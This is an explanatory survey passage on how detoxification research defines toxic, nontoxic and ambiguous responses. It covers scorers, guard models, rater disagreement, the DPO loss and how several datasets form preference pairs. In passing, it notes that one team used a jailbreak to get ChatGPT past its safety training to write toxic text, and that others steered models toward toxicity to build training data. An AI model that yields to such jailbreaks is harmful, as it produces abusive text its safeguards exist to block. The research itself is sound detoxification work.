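# Defining toxic, nontoxic and ambiguous responses in preference data for detoxifying language models

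## What toxic, nontoxic and ambiguous mean, and what a preference pair is

Detoxification means changing a language model so that it produces less toxic text. In one common method, people or programs judge how toxic several responses to the same prompt are. The developer then pairs a less toxic response with a more toxic one and trains the model towards the first and away from the second. The method depends on accurate judgements, and some responses are much harder to judge than others.

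In a mild prompt, someone might say that their first loaf of bread came out hard as a rock and ask what went wrong. One response suggests that the yeast was dead and explains how to test it in warm water. Another insults the baker's intelligence and orders them out of the kitchen. A third says only, "Congratulations, you've invented the brick." Nearly everyone would call the first response nontoxic and the second toxic. The third is ambiguous because a person who sees only that sentence cannot tell whether it is a tease between friends or something closer to mockery, as it would be from a shop's help desk to an upset customer.

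A toxic response is a model output that is rude, disrespectful, hateful or otherwise abusive according to a stated rule, a rater or a scorer. A rater is a person who labels text, and a scorer is a program that gives it a toxicity score, usually from 0 to 1. A nontoxic response is one that is not toxic by the same standard. An ambiguous response is one whose label remains unsettled. Work on detoxification has no standard scheme for all three, so a label's meaning depends on the rule, rater or scorer that produced it.

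### Toxic, hateful and unsafe

Most researchers take their definition of "toxic" from Perspective API, a free scorer that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. The tool's explanatory page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The tool also offers separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit text. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool, and they dispute both its definition and its scores. Jigsaw will keep the service running only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

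The definition covers the manner of a comment and how that manner affects a conversation. It does not cover whether the comment is false or whether acting on it would hurt anyone, though people often confuse both with toxicity.

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes hate speech as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. The same page notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The insult to the baker is toxic but isn't hate speech, since it attacks someone for a bad loaf and not for belonging to a group. A calm paragraph arguing that some ethnic group is inferior fits the UN's description even if it contains no rude words.

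"Unsafe" is wider still, and is the term used for guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses under a written policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents an early policy of this kind with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. In its example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and is told to go to the zoo and steal one. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning, even though it isn't impolite. Under the self-harm category, a reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves is a violation if it has no links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive.

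The violence and hate category covers slurs, but none of the six categories covers plain rudeness, such as insulting a stranger's baking. The training data has the same emphasis. Of the 7,447 responses that Meta's in-house testers labelled unsafe, 4,292 were criminal planning and 1,909 were violence and hate. A developer who turned those labels into preference pairs would mostly be training a model not to help with crimes, which may be worthwhile but is different from detoxification.

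Guard models also disagree about what counts as "unsafe". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 13 hazard categories for a later version of Llama Guard, including elections, intellectual property and specialised advice. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) puts insults and offensive language in a broad category of "unethical acts", along with defamation and extremism. The rude reply to the baker therefore violates Qwen's policy but not Llama Guard's.

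### Labels, scores and thresholds

A label is a category, such as toxic or nontoxic. A score is a number, and a threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a label. Suppose a scorer gives the brick joke 0.6. The joke is labelled toxic if the threshold is 0.5 and nontoxic if it is 0.7. Researchers have used both cut-offs, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that many papers never report which. A developer can also set two thresholds, say 0.3 and 0.7, and treat responses that score between them as ambiguous.

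Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a Perspective score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain that a comment is toxic, not that the comment is more severe. On that reading, a vicious remark in unusual words might score 0.5 and a routine swearword 0.9. A middling score means the classifier is uncertain, but people shown the same text may easily agree about whether it is toxic.

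Human labels also depend on a threshold, which is the share of raters who must call a comment toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses 1.25 million news comments and labels a comment toxic when at least half of its raters did. Most of the comments had four raters, so a two-two tie is labeled toxic. A rule that required a strict majority would label the same comment nontoxic. Under either rule, the dataset shows a single label, and the tie is visible only if the individual votes were kept.

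### Where ambiguity comes from

A response can end up ambiguous in four different ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

In the simplest kind of ambiguity, a single rater can't tell whether a text is toxic. Welbl and colleagues let raters choose "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "I'm not sure". They told raters to use "I'm not sure" for text that might be toxic depending on the context, and to prefer it when in doubt. Only about 1% of the labels were "not sure", and the researchers dropped those before averaging the rest.

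Raters can also disagree when each of them is sure. The same study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.48 across all the models. Almost nobody had picked "not sure", so most of the disagreement must have been between raters who had chosen a definite label. For example, one continuation in which a speaker complained about politicians got two votes for nontoxic and one for toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some form of disagreement on 85% of comments, a figure that includes disagreement over whether a comment was acceptable on any platform. A dataset that records ambiguity only through a "not sure" option will therefore miss most of it.

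Scorers also conflict. Yue and Vance asked several language models the question the original human raters had answered, including its "hard to say" option. The raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, and Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22% toxic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, put more than half its probability on the toxic answers for 57% of them, so the two models must have given opposite labels to at least a third of the comments. Some of the conflict came from Haiku's response to pronouns. It flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article when the comment said "you" but not when it said "they". These were news comments, not chatbot replies, and Haiku did not over-flag "you" in the one set of chatbot dialogues that Yue and Vance tried. Still, a conflict between scorers may reflect a quirk of one model rather than anything contestable in the text.

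A response can also be ambiguous because context is missing, as with the brick joke. Welbl and colleagues list the kinds of text that their raters found unclear, including sarcasm, quotations of toxic text, neutral reporting on war or crime, rudeness towards hateful groups, and reclaimed slurs whose acceptability depends on the speaker's identity. Machine-written text makes this worse, since there may be no earlier conversation and no human author to ask about. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that for many of the most disputed tweets, a reader would need more context to know whether the writer meant to offend. The missing context can also be the prompt. In an example from the Welbl study's instructions, the prompt is about where poor people don't deserve to live. The continuation "in nice houses" is toxic and "in squalor" isn't, though neither is rude on its own.

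These causes overlap in practice. A rater who lacks context may guess confidently, and the result looks like a difference of opinion. Vague instructions can have the same effect. If the guidelines don't settle whether an insult is toxic when the writer quotes it to object, raters will decide for themselves. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the reasons why toxicity raters disagree into differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and randomness. It also separates disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that persists because people hold different views about what is rude. This distinction seems to matter more than the categories. For offensive language, the second kind may be more common. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites work by Sandri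 and colleagues that compared careless labelling, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was dominant.

Qwen3Guard has the closest thing to a published three-way scheme. Its policy sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, where "controversial" means that the harm may depend on context or that different applications may disagree about it. The Qwen Team had few examples labelled controversial, so it used models to label more. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one stricter and one looser, by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and text on which the two models conflicted was labelled controversial. Many of the controversial labels therefore record a conflict between two models, which is not how the policy defines the term. Users can run the finished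 guard model in a strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. For the bread prompt, a developer might choose the yeast advice and reject the insult.

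Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a popular way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a replacement for a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate reward model, a network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO minimises a single quantity, the loss, which for one pair is:

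$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (w for "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "loser"). The model in training gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the model from before DPO, and its weights stay frozen. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger constant $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the reference. The loss for a whole dataset is the average of $\ell$ over its pairs.

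At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the yeast advice twice as likely and the insult half as likely, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss would also be about 0.626 if both responses became rarer, with the advice falling to half its original probability and the insult to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the difference between the logs of the two ratios.

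In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) write the DPO loss with the nontoxic continuation as the preferred response and the toxic continuation as the rejected one. This is a natural setup that reflects how they built their data, but the loss doesn't require the preferred response to be nontoxic.

Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a preference probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of −5 and −6. A preference pair therefore records which response is better, but not whether the better one is good. A kind answer paired with a curt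 one can have the same preference probability as a nasty answer paired with a vile one.

The brick joke, for example, is the chosen response when paired with the insult and the rejected response when paired with the yeast advice. Both pairs are correct, but neither establishes whether the joke is toxic.

Whether a chosen response is also nontoxic thus depends on the recipe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the model writes five responses to each prompt, and the one with the lowest toxicity score is chosen while the one with the highest is rejected. If the five scores happened to be 0.62, 0.70, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.93, the response at 0.62 would be chosen, although a threshold of 0.5 would label it toxic. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) closes that gap. Its recipe accepts a chosen response only if Perspective scores it at 0.5 or below, and it also demands a margin,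 meaning a minimum difference in score between chosen and rejected, of 0.3. It would throw the same five responses out. (If Welbl and colleagues are right about what the scores mean, though, that margin is a gap in the classifier's confidence and not necessarily in how rude the two responses are.)

Similarly, a rejected response may not be toxic. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), which reuses the pairs that Lee and colleagues built, notes that not all of the rejected samples are entirely toxic. Training on a pair of harmless responses still moves the model away from one of them, and swapped labels train it to prefer the more toxic response.

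### RealToxicityPrompts

Researchers usually use *RealToxicityPrompts* to test whether this training worked. To build it, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to score sentences from a large collection of English web pages. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale to get enough toxic ones, then cut each sentence in half. The first halves became about 100,000 prompts, and the roughly 22,000 that scored 0.5 or more count as toxic. The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

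One metric, expected maximum toxicity, takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages those maxima over the prompts. Another, probability of toxicity, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations crosses 0.5. On nontoxic prompts, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48. On toxic prompts, these rose to 0.75 and 0.88.

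Both metrics use the worst of 25 continuations, so they are sensitive to rare failures and make a model seem worse than it would to someone reading one continuation at a time. If each continuation independently had a one-in-forty chance of crossing the threshold, about 47% of prompts would still count as producing toxicity.

The probability metric has no ambiguous category, so a continuation that scores 0.49 passes and one that scores 0.51 fails. The continuations are at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Welbl and colleagues found that this can leave too little context for a judgement, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that the scorer misclassifies as a swearword.

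## How published datasets turn labelled responses into pairs

Some researchers generate both responses in a preference pair by controlling how a model writes them, and never score the results. Others collect several responses to a prompt and use a scorer, a guard model or another language model to sort them. Very few say how to handle an ambiguous response, so rules they wrote for another purpose usually determine what happens to it.

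### Labels by construction

Lee and colleagues produced two continuations of each prompt, an ordinary one and one steered towards toxicity, and labelled them accordingly. The prompts were sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. GPT-2 generated the chosen continuation by taking the most probable next token each time. For the rejected one, they used PPLM, which steers a language model with a small classifier as it generates text. This produced 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000.

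The classifier was a probe, which takes a model's internal activations as its input instead of the finished text. Lee and colleagues had trained it on a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 comments that already carried toxic or nontoxic labels, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. While GPT-2 writes, PPLM calculates which change to the activations would make the probe more confident of toxicity, and shifts them that way. The aim is to sample a continuation $y$ that has the attribute $a$, here toxicity, according to

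$$p(y \mid a) \propto p(y)\,p(a \mid y)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that GPT-2 would have generated $y$ without steering, and the second is the probe's estimate of the probability that $y$ is toxic. Steering therefore makes toxic continuations more likely, but GPT-2 can still produce a bland one if the first factor is large enough.

Lee and colleagues label a continuation "toxic" if GPT-2 generated it with steering and "nontoxic" if GPT-2 generated it without steering. They label ambiguous text the same way, and they describe no later check of the continuations by a person or a scorer.

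*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* notes that some of the rejected samples are not entirely toxic and prints a few of the pairs. One pair is about the comic characters Sam & Max. The chosen continuation summarises an episode in which the gang visits a family farm. The rejected one calls several episodes great and says that one is worth a look. It contains nothing objectionable apart from the word "Kill" in an invented title. In another pair, the chosen text is about a political advertisement, while the rejected text crudely describes a rapper. These two texts differ in topic as well as toxicity, so a model could reduce its loss partly by learning which topics to avoid.

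Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, keep the topic fixed by asking for paraphrases. They gave harmless sentences to an uncensored version of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and asked for either a paraphrase or a very toxic paraphrase. They labelled each output by the instruction that produced it. To show how close the two versions can be, they compare a sentence that dismisses an essay as rubbish with "The essay should be improved." Their training method compares sets of paraphrases, with up to five neutral and five to eight toxic paraphrases per sentence. It uses a different loss from DPO, but the same data could just as easily supply preference pairs.

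In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) also prompt models for toxic text. They add a check because not every response will be toxic.

A dataset can also take its labels from existing collections. Byun (2024), in *Simplifying Large Language Model Alignment and Detoxification*, assembled 10,000 preference pairs from four of them. Two of these, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test language models for social stereotypes. Byun marked the stereotypical sentence as rejected and its less stereotypical or anti-stereotypical counterpart as chosen. A third collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, records which of two assistant replies a crowd worker preferred for being helpful and harmless. The fourth, Truthy DPO, concerns truthfulness and when a model should speak as if it were human.

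None of these labels means toxic or nontoxic. A stereotype can be polite, and a reply can be rejected because it was unhelpful. Byun also acknowledges that some of the chosen sentences from CrowS-Pairs are toxic because they insult a majority group instead of a minority, such as one that says straight men are untrustworthy.

The 1,016 pairs from Truthy DPO originally included a system prompt that assigned the model a persona, and the better answer may depend on that persona. Byun removed the system prompts but kept the labels, and noted that the pairs might need revision as a result. About a tenth of the dataset may therefore lack context that helped determine which response was better.

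### Labels by rewriting

Another way to keep the topic fixed is to rewrite a toxic text. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) use a single model to generate, judge and rewrite the responses. The model first writes freely and flags expressions in its own output as toxic. The most frequent of these form a "signal list". The model then responds to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written toxicity. Whenever it produces an expression on the list, it pauses to judge whether the sentence is toxic. It leaves benign sentences unchanged and rewrites toxic ones, and each toxic sentence and its rewrite become a pair. The model continues from the rewrite, so one prompt can yield several pairs.

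An ambiguous sentence enters this dataset only if it contains a listed expression and the model then classifies it as toxic. "Congratulations, you've invented the brick" probably contains no listed expression, so the model would never assess it. The list can include phrases that are offensive only in context, which helps, and the researchers picked models that made few mistakes when classifying ToxiGen sentences. Still, the same model writes, classifies and rewrites the sentences, and is then trained on the result. If it classifies some kind of insult as harmless, that insult produces no pair, and training doesn't correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also don't describe a second check on the rewrite.

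*LLM in the Loop* (2025), which presents a dataset of rewritten hate speech, does include a check for remaining toxicity. A language model answers "yes" or "no" to whether each rewrite is still toxic, and the researchers discard every rewrite that gets a "yes". They compared these answers with the scores of a separate toxicity classifier, counting a text as toxic if it scored above 0.9. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges and is interpreted much like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72. A rewrite that scored 0.85 would count as nontoxic, so the comparison is better evidence that the check catches blatant toxicity than that it handles borderline rewrites well.

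Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, come closest to using "ambiguous" as a label. Their system, DetoxLLM, includes a step that removes what they call "ambiguous data". They began with posts from ten sources, including Twitter, Reddit and Fox News, and merged labels such as "hate" and "offensive" into a single toxic label. ChatGPT then wrote the opposite version of each post, so that a toxic post gained a nontoxic partner and a nontoxic post gained a toxic one. (This took a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training.)

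To filter the pairs, Khondaker and colleagues trained six toxicity classifiers, each on data from a different source, because a post that is acceptable on one platform may be toxic on another. They kept a pair only if at least one classifier labelled the toxic text toxic and all six labelled the nontoxic text nontoxic.

This rule keeps text that the classifiers disagree on out of the nontoxic side of a pair but allows it on the toxic side. If five classifiers label a post nontoxic and one labels it toxic, the post can be used only as the toxic half. This may do little harm in DetoxLLM, a rewriting tool that takes the toxic text as an input, not as a rejected response. It would matter more if someone reused the pairs for DPO, because training would then push the model away from text that most of the classifiers had labelled nontoxic.

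The filter kept 72% of the pairs (16,212 of 22,614, summing the counts for the ten sources). It kept the smallest share, 51%, from a set of synthetic test cases called HateCheck, and the largest, 85%, from messages that people had sent to two chatbots. ChatGPT had written one side of every pair on request, so the share removed is a useful indication of how often labels by construction might fail. Some of the 28% removed must reflect classifier errors or the strictness of the rule for nontoxic text. But a dataset without any check keeps all such pairs, including those with wrong labels.

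Some toxic text cannot be made nontoxic without changing its meaning. If the whole point of a message is that some group of people is worthless, a polite paraphrase is still hateful. Khondaker and colleagues call this non-detoxifiability. ParaDetox, an earlier collection of rewrites by crowd workers, excluded such text. DetoxLLM keeps it and produces a nontoxic version with a different meaning. A second model, a paraphrase detector, then compares the two versions and triggers a warning to the user if their meanings differ. The detector's training labels came from ChatGPT, which was given five hand-labelled examples.

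Everyone may agree that a text is toxic even if nobody can detoxify it, so such text isn't necessarily ambiguous. The difficulty is finding a nontoxic text to pair with it. This is a serious problem for a tool that edits people's posts, because the tool also fails if it changes what someone meant. It is much less serious for a preference pair, because a chatbot doesn't need to preserve the meaning of its own insult. A refusal or a change of subject could be a good chosen response.

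### Labels by rank

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* forms pairs by ranking alone. It takes five responses to each prompt and labels the least toxic as chosen and the most toxic as rejected. Each prompt contains one of 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments, and an instruction to respond to it. The model is a version of Google's small Gemma-3-1B without alignment training.

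Wehner and Fritz tried two ways of scoring responses. In one, a RoBERTa classifier, a small language model, gave the text a toxicity score. In the other, a probe scored the activations of the model writing the response. They trained the probe on 500 responses that the classifier had labelled using a threshold of 0.5, so the two methods share a definition of toxicity. They did not use this threshold to select pairs, and they required no minimum gap between the chosen and rejected scores.

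Ranking is useful when many responses are ambiguous, because it requires deciding only which response is more toxic, not whether any of them is toxic. But it produces a pair for every prompt, even when there is no toxic response to reject. Before training, 23% of the model's responses to held-out prompts scored 0.5 or more, the classifier's threshold for toxicity. If each of five responses independently had a 23% chance of doing so, all five would score below 0.5 for $0.77^5$, or about 27%, of prompts. The real share is probably higher, because toxic responses will cluster on the comments that provoke them most. So in perhaps a quarter or more of the pairs, the rejected response was nontoxic by the classifier's threshold.

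### Thresholds and margins

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, give two reasons for filtering pairs. If the two responses are almost equally safe, the pair gives the model a weak or misleading signal, so they require a margin of 0.3. If the preferred response is itself unsafe, the model learns to favour less harmful text over more harmful text, which is not the same as learning to be safe. They address this with a limit of 0.5 on the chosen score.

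Arif and colleagues took prompts from the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, which tends to elicit very toxic continuations. For each prompt, they generated 25 responses from an original model and 25 from a version that other researchers had already detoxified. The chosen response is the detoxified model's least toxic one, if it is within the limit, and the rejected response is one from the original model that satisfies the margin.

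The rejected response does not have to reach a minimum toxicity score. If the chosen response scores 0.05, a response at 0.36 is far enough above it to be rejected, although it falls below the usual 0.5 threshold for toxicity. A response with the same ambiguous score could be chosen for another prompt if the detoxified model produced nothing less toxic.

The limit on the chosen score probably excluded very little. When Arif and colleagues tested three detoxified models on held-out prompts, the models gave no toxic responses to between 53% and 83% of the prompts, depending on the model, so the least toxic of 25 responses must usually have scored far below 0.5. The original models gave at least one toxic response to 97% or more of the prompts, so a suitable rejected response was nearly always available. The filters would matter more with fewer responses per prompt, or with models closer in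 toxicity.

The published formula defines the margin as the absolute difference between the two toxicity scores. Taken literally, it would accept a pair whose chosen response scores 0.45 and whose rejected response scores 0.10, even though the accompanying text makes clear that the rejected response should be the more toxic one. The formula should therefore omit the absolute value.

The effect of a minimum score gap depends on the scale. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a recipe in which a judge model gives each response to a safety prompt a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response is chosen if it scores above 3, and the lowest-scoring one is rejected if it scores at least one point lower. On this scale, a one-point minimum gap excludes only ties. A response that scores 4 can be rejected in favour of one that scores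 5, even though it could be chosen for another prompt. A response that scores 3, the middle of the scale, can be rejected but never chosen.

When several responses tie for the highest score, the developers pick one at random, and when several tie for the lowest, they pick at most two. They also discard any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the model might otherwise learn to prefer shorter or longer answers instead of safer ones.

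### Verdicts from an AI judge

For requests that invite harmful answers, such as those asking for dangerous instructions, Arif and colleagues used classifications from Llama Guard 3 instead of the scores. They kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3 classified the safer model's response as safe and the original model's response as unsafe.

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, apply similar logic with a general-purpose model as the judge. They took conversations from HH-RLHF, removed the assistant's last reply and had their own model write two new ones, one at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and the other at 1.5, which makes word choice more random. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat then labelled each reply as chosen or rejected. They dropped the example if both replies got the same label.

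Discarding pairs in which the judge gives both replies the same label removes some ambiguous cases, but it also removes many clear ones. Losing a pair of nontoxic replies does no harm, but losing a pair of toxic ones can. If a model gives only abusive replies to a prompt, that prompt disappears from the data, even though it is where the model most needs correcting. An ambiguous reply still stays in the data whenever the judge gives the other reply in its pair the opposite label.

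Kim and Lee also add a third reply to each example. Before the preference training, they fine-tuned their model on about 8,000 dialogues that ended in a reply crowd workers had labelled unsafe. Each dialogue carried a control token, and adding that token to a new conversation prompts the model to write a harmful reply. The judge doesn't assess this reply, so its label depends on how it was produced, as in the data of Lee and colleagues.

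The training loss then pushes the model away from both the rejected reply and the deliberately toxic one. Kim and Lee argue that training on chosen and rejected replies alone can be unstable because the criteria behind those labels may be ambiguous. This is plausible for HH-RLHF conversations, where one reply may be chosen for being more helpful and another for being less rude. The deliberately toxic reply gives the model a more explicit example of what to avoid, if the control token works.

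### A scorer and a guard model together

Zhao and colleagues use two automatic judges, Perspective and Llama Guard 2, in a method called DivDetox. They collect toxic responses with eleven instructions, one for each of eleven categories of harm, and accompany each instruction with examples. They collect safe responses from the same model without any such instruction. Each response $y$ then gets a total

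$$t(y) = s(y) + 0.5\,g(y)$$

where $s(y)$ is its Perspective score, and $g(y)$ is 1 if Llama Guard 2 classifies it as unsafe and 0 if not. If 0.5 is the threshold for Perspective, a total below 0.5 means that both judges cleared the response. A total between 0.5 and 1 means that one of them flagged it, and a total above 1 means that both did.

Zhao and colleagues put a response from the uninstructed model in the safe set if its total is at most 0.1, and a response to one of the toxic instructions in the toxic set if its total is at least 0.5. They leave out all other responses. For each of 500 training prompts, they take one safe and seven toxic responses from these sets, and they use a modified DPO loss that compares a safe response with several toxic ones at once.

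The gap between 0.1 and 0.5 works as an ambiguous category, though Zhao and colleagues don't call it one. It includes only responses that Llama Guard 2 clears and Perspective scores in the lower middle of its range. If the judges disagree, even sharply, the total is at least 0.5 and the response counts as toxic rather than ambiguous. For example, a response that Perspective scores at 0.04 gets a total of 0.54 if Llama Guard 2 flags it.

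Zhao and colleagues use two judges because either may be wrong, and they give four examples of such errors. Perspective cleared two sentences that Llama Guard 2 flagged, and Llama Guard 2 cleared two that Perspective flagged. A human labelled all four unsafe, which seems to support counting a split verdict as toxic. But four selected examples don't show how often a human would side with the stricter judge. Two of the four are also debatable. One reports that women accused a man of humiliating them, and another reports that a comedian criticised someone for calling a woman stupid. Both describe abuse without endorsing it, and reports and quotations of this kind were among the texts that raters in Welbl and colleagues' study found unclear.

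The judges' results may also differ because they measure different things. Llama Guard 2 takes the prompt into account, while Perspective scores the continuation alone. Llama Guard 2's eleven categories include specialised advice, privacy and intellectual property, so the toxic set can contain text that is unsafe but not rude. One of the examples that Zhao and colleagues use to elicit violations tells the reader to feel free to plagiarise, which few people would call toxic in Perspective's sense. A response like this goes into the toxic set if the guard model flags it, however low its Perspective score is.

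Zhao and colleagues partly compensate for this in the loss, where they reuse the total as a weight. A response with a total of 0.54 gets a weight of 0.54, while one that both judges flag might get 1.4. Disputed responses still count as toxic, but training pushes the model away from them less strongly.

### Six responses under three recipes

To compare the recipes, suppose a developer has six responses to one prompt, with the Perspective scores and guard verdicts below. The example ignores which model wrote each response. This matters in the real recipes because Arif and colleagues take the chosen and rejected responses from different models, and Zhao and colleagues take the safe and toxic responses from different instructions.

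| Response | Perspective score | Guard verdict | Rank | Threshold and margin | Two judges (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | safe | chosen | chosen | can be chosen (0.03) |
| B | 0.08 | safe | unused | unused | can be chosen (0.08) |
| C | 0.30 | safe | unused | unused | unused (0.30) |
| D | 0.04 | unsafe | unused | unused | can be rejected (0.54) |
| E | 0.62 | safe | unused | can be rejected | can be rejected (0.62) |
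| F | 0.90 | unsafe | rejected | can be rejected | can be rejected (1.40) |

Ranking by Perspective score gives one pair, with A chosen and F rejected. The threshold-and-margin recipe also chooses A, but it can reject either E or F, because both score more than 0.3 above A. C narrowly misses the margin, with a gap of 0.27. With two judges, either A or B can be chosen and any of D, E and F can be rejected, which allows six pairs.

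All three recipes rank A above F because the two judges agree about those responses. The recipes differ most over D, which might be polite but dangerous medical advice. Perspective gives D the second-lowest toxicity score of the six, but the guard model labels it unsafe. The first two recipes leave D out only because A scores 0.01 lower. Without A, both would choose D, while the two-judge recipe would still treat it as toxic. The same response to the same prompt can therefore be preferred in one dataset and rejected in another.

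C is borderline in a different way, because the guard model classifies it as safe but its Perspective score, though low, is too high for Zhao and colleagues' safe set. The threshold-and-margin recipe accepts scores up to 0.5, so C could be the chosen response if it were the mildest available. Under the ranking recipe, it could be the rejected response if all the others were milder.

Now suppose that all six responses score between 0.02 and 0.05 and that the guard model clears every one. The threshold-and-margin recipe gives no pair, because the largest gap is 0.03. The two-judge recipe gives no pair either, because no response counts as toxic. Ranking still gives a pair, with the response at 0.02 chosen and the one at 0.05 rejected. Both are nontoxic by any threshold in this section, and a reader might well prefer the rejected one. The standard DPO loss doesn't include the toxicity scores,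 so training starts with the same loss on this pair as on A and F. If a developer applied ranking alone to a model that was already polite, most of the dataset could be pairs like this.

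## What studies of human raters show about borderline responses

Automatic scorers learn to identify toxicity from human judgments. Perspective, for example, was trained on online comments that raters had labelled. When raters disagree about a comment, the scorer has no settled label to learn from. Developers who ask people to label model responses directly face the same problem.

### What an "unsure" option misses

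Welbl and colleagues showed each model continuation, with its prompt, to at least three raters from a pool of 49. Only about 1% of the answers were "not sure".

Agreement was modest all the same, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the ordinary model's continuations, almost the same as for all the models together. The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average difference between two raters' answers to the same continuation, and $D_e$ is the average difference between two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset. For this calculation, Welbl and colleagues counted "not toxic" as 0, "not sure" as 0.5 and both toxic options as 1. An alpha of 0.49 means that raters looking at the same text disagreed about half as much as random pairs of answers would.

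Suppose 20% of all the answers were "toxic" and nearly all the rest "not toxic". Two random answers would then differ 32% of the time, and an alpha of 0.49 would mean that two raters of the same continuation differed about 16% of the time. If "not sure" answers make up 1% of the total, at most 2% of pairs contain one, and each such pair usually adds only half a disagreement. The "not sure" answers would therefore account for only about one of the 16 percentage points. The rest must come from raters who gave definite and opposite answers.

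A developer can't work out from alpha alone how many labels are in dispute. If only 5% of the answers were "toxic", the same alpha would mean two raters differed about 5% of the time. Welbl and colleagues oversampled text with high Perspective scores, so their raters probably disagreed more often than they would have on a random sample of the same models' output.

Raters may avoid "not sure" because it asks about their own certainty. If one rater finds a joke plainly harmless and another finds it plainly offensive, neither is unsure. People who know what the labels are for may use the category more freely. In a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations that mentioned the word "gay" and that Perspective had flagged, and judged 34% toxic, 32% not toxic and 34% unclear. These were unusually hard cases, but 34% is still far above the 1% for "not sure".

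The instructions also left raters unsure how to treat discriminatory political opinions, sexually explicit text such as an article on sexual health, flirtation, and text that made only partial sense. Welbl and colleagues expect clearer rules to raise agreement, but add that even experts with better definitions may disagree. A guideline could settle whether sex education counts as toxic, but it would not help raters judge a reclaimed slur when the text doesn't identify the speaker. A rule about discriminatory political opinions would make labels more consistent only by imposing a position that some raters reject.

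The researchers argue that it isn't safe for a language model to use reclaimed slurs, even where members of the targeted group can, because a model has no identity. They accept that this would be the wrong rule for some applications.

### What a majority vote hides

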